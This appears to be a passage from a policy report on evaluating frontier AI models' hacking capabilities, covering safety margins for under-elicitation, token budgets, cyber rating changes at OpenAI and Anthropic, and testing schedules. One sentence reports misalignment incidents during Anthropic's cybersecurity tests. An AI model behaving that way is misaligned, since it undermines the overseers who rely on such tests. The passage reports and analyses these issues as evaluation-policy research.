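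Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of policy changes that the evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to show a sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as choosing the best of several attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the figure with a requirement to match the effort of likely attackers and to estimate informally how much further the model might improve.

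The other rules don't give a number either. The EU chapter requires a margin for under-elicitation and for gains after the assessment, but the developer sets its size. Google's September 2025 version used alert thresholds, set so that a model should reach them before it reaches the dangerous level.

For hacking, the margin may have to be large. In AISI's tests, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the leading time horizon sevenfold, equal to about 13 months of progress at AISI's February rate. A developer that tested only with the small budget would need a margin of more than a year just to cover the effect of a larger one. Developers generally test with larger budgets, so their margins could be smaller, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

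### Updates that changed a cyber rating

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, an update within the GPT-5 line, as High in cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had given that rating, and OpenAI described the decision as a precaution. The model showed a clear gain over GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI's cyber range, but not on its capture-the-flag tasks or CVE-Bench. Someone who relied on either of the last two tests to decide whether the update needed a full evaluation could have skipped it.

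A rating can also change before a release. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had concluded this the night before, from expert assessments and internal tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

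In both cases, OpenAI acted without proof that the model had reached the higher level, because it could not rule that out. This approach provides an unquantified safety margin, since weak or incomplete evidence leads to more caution. It also means that the date of a rating change is a poor measure of when the capability appeared.

A scheduled review can change a rating without a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low after incidents during cybersecurity tests. That estimate does not rate hacking ability. No developer appears to have published a case in which a better scaffold or a larger budget changed the cyber rating of a model already on sale.

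### Testing at release or continuously

Outsiders can check a release-based trigger because they can see when a product appears and whether a report came with it. The developer also has time to do one evaluation thoroughly. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritise frequency over thoroughness and better methods, and even then it finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

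But a release-based trigger makes evaluation dates depend on the developer's marketing schedule. A developer can improve a checkpoint, loosen its safeguards or add memory management to its scaffold without announcing a new model. Time-based triggers catch some of these changes late. If one model's time horizon grew as fast as AISI's February trend, it would be 2.4 times as long after six months. Most individual models probably improve more slowly, because the trend includes gains from new releases.

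Continuous testing catches changes sooner but also produces false alarms. A monthly test with a 5% chance of wrongly detecting a gain has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Continuous testing is also harder for outsiders to verify, because they cannot see internal checkpoints or judge whether a developer overlooked a "material" gain. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

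The EU chapter's mix of frequent light tests and occasional full assessments is a sensible compromise for hacking, where automated tests are cheap for a leading developer. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,600. The light tests would have to include tasks hard enough to show a gain, and someone would have to keep adding better scaffolds. To make the testing easier to verify, a developer could log a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint it deploys, and an auditor could compare that log with the developer's test dates.
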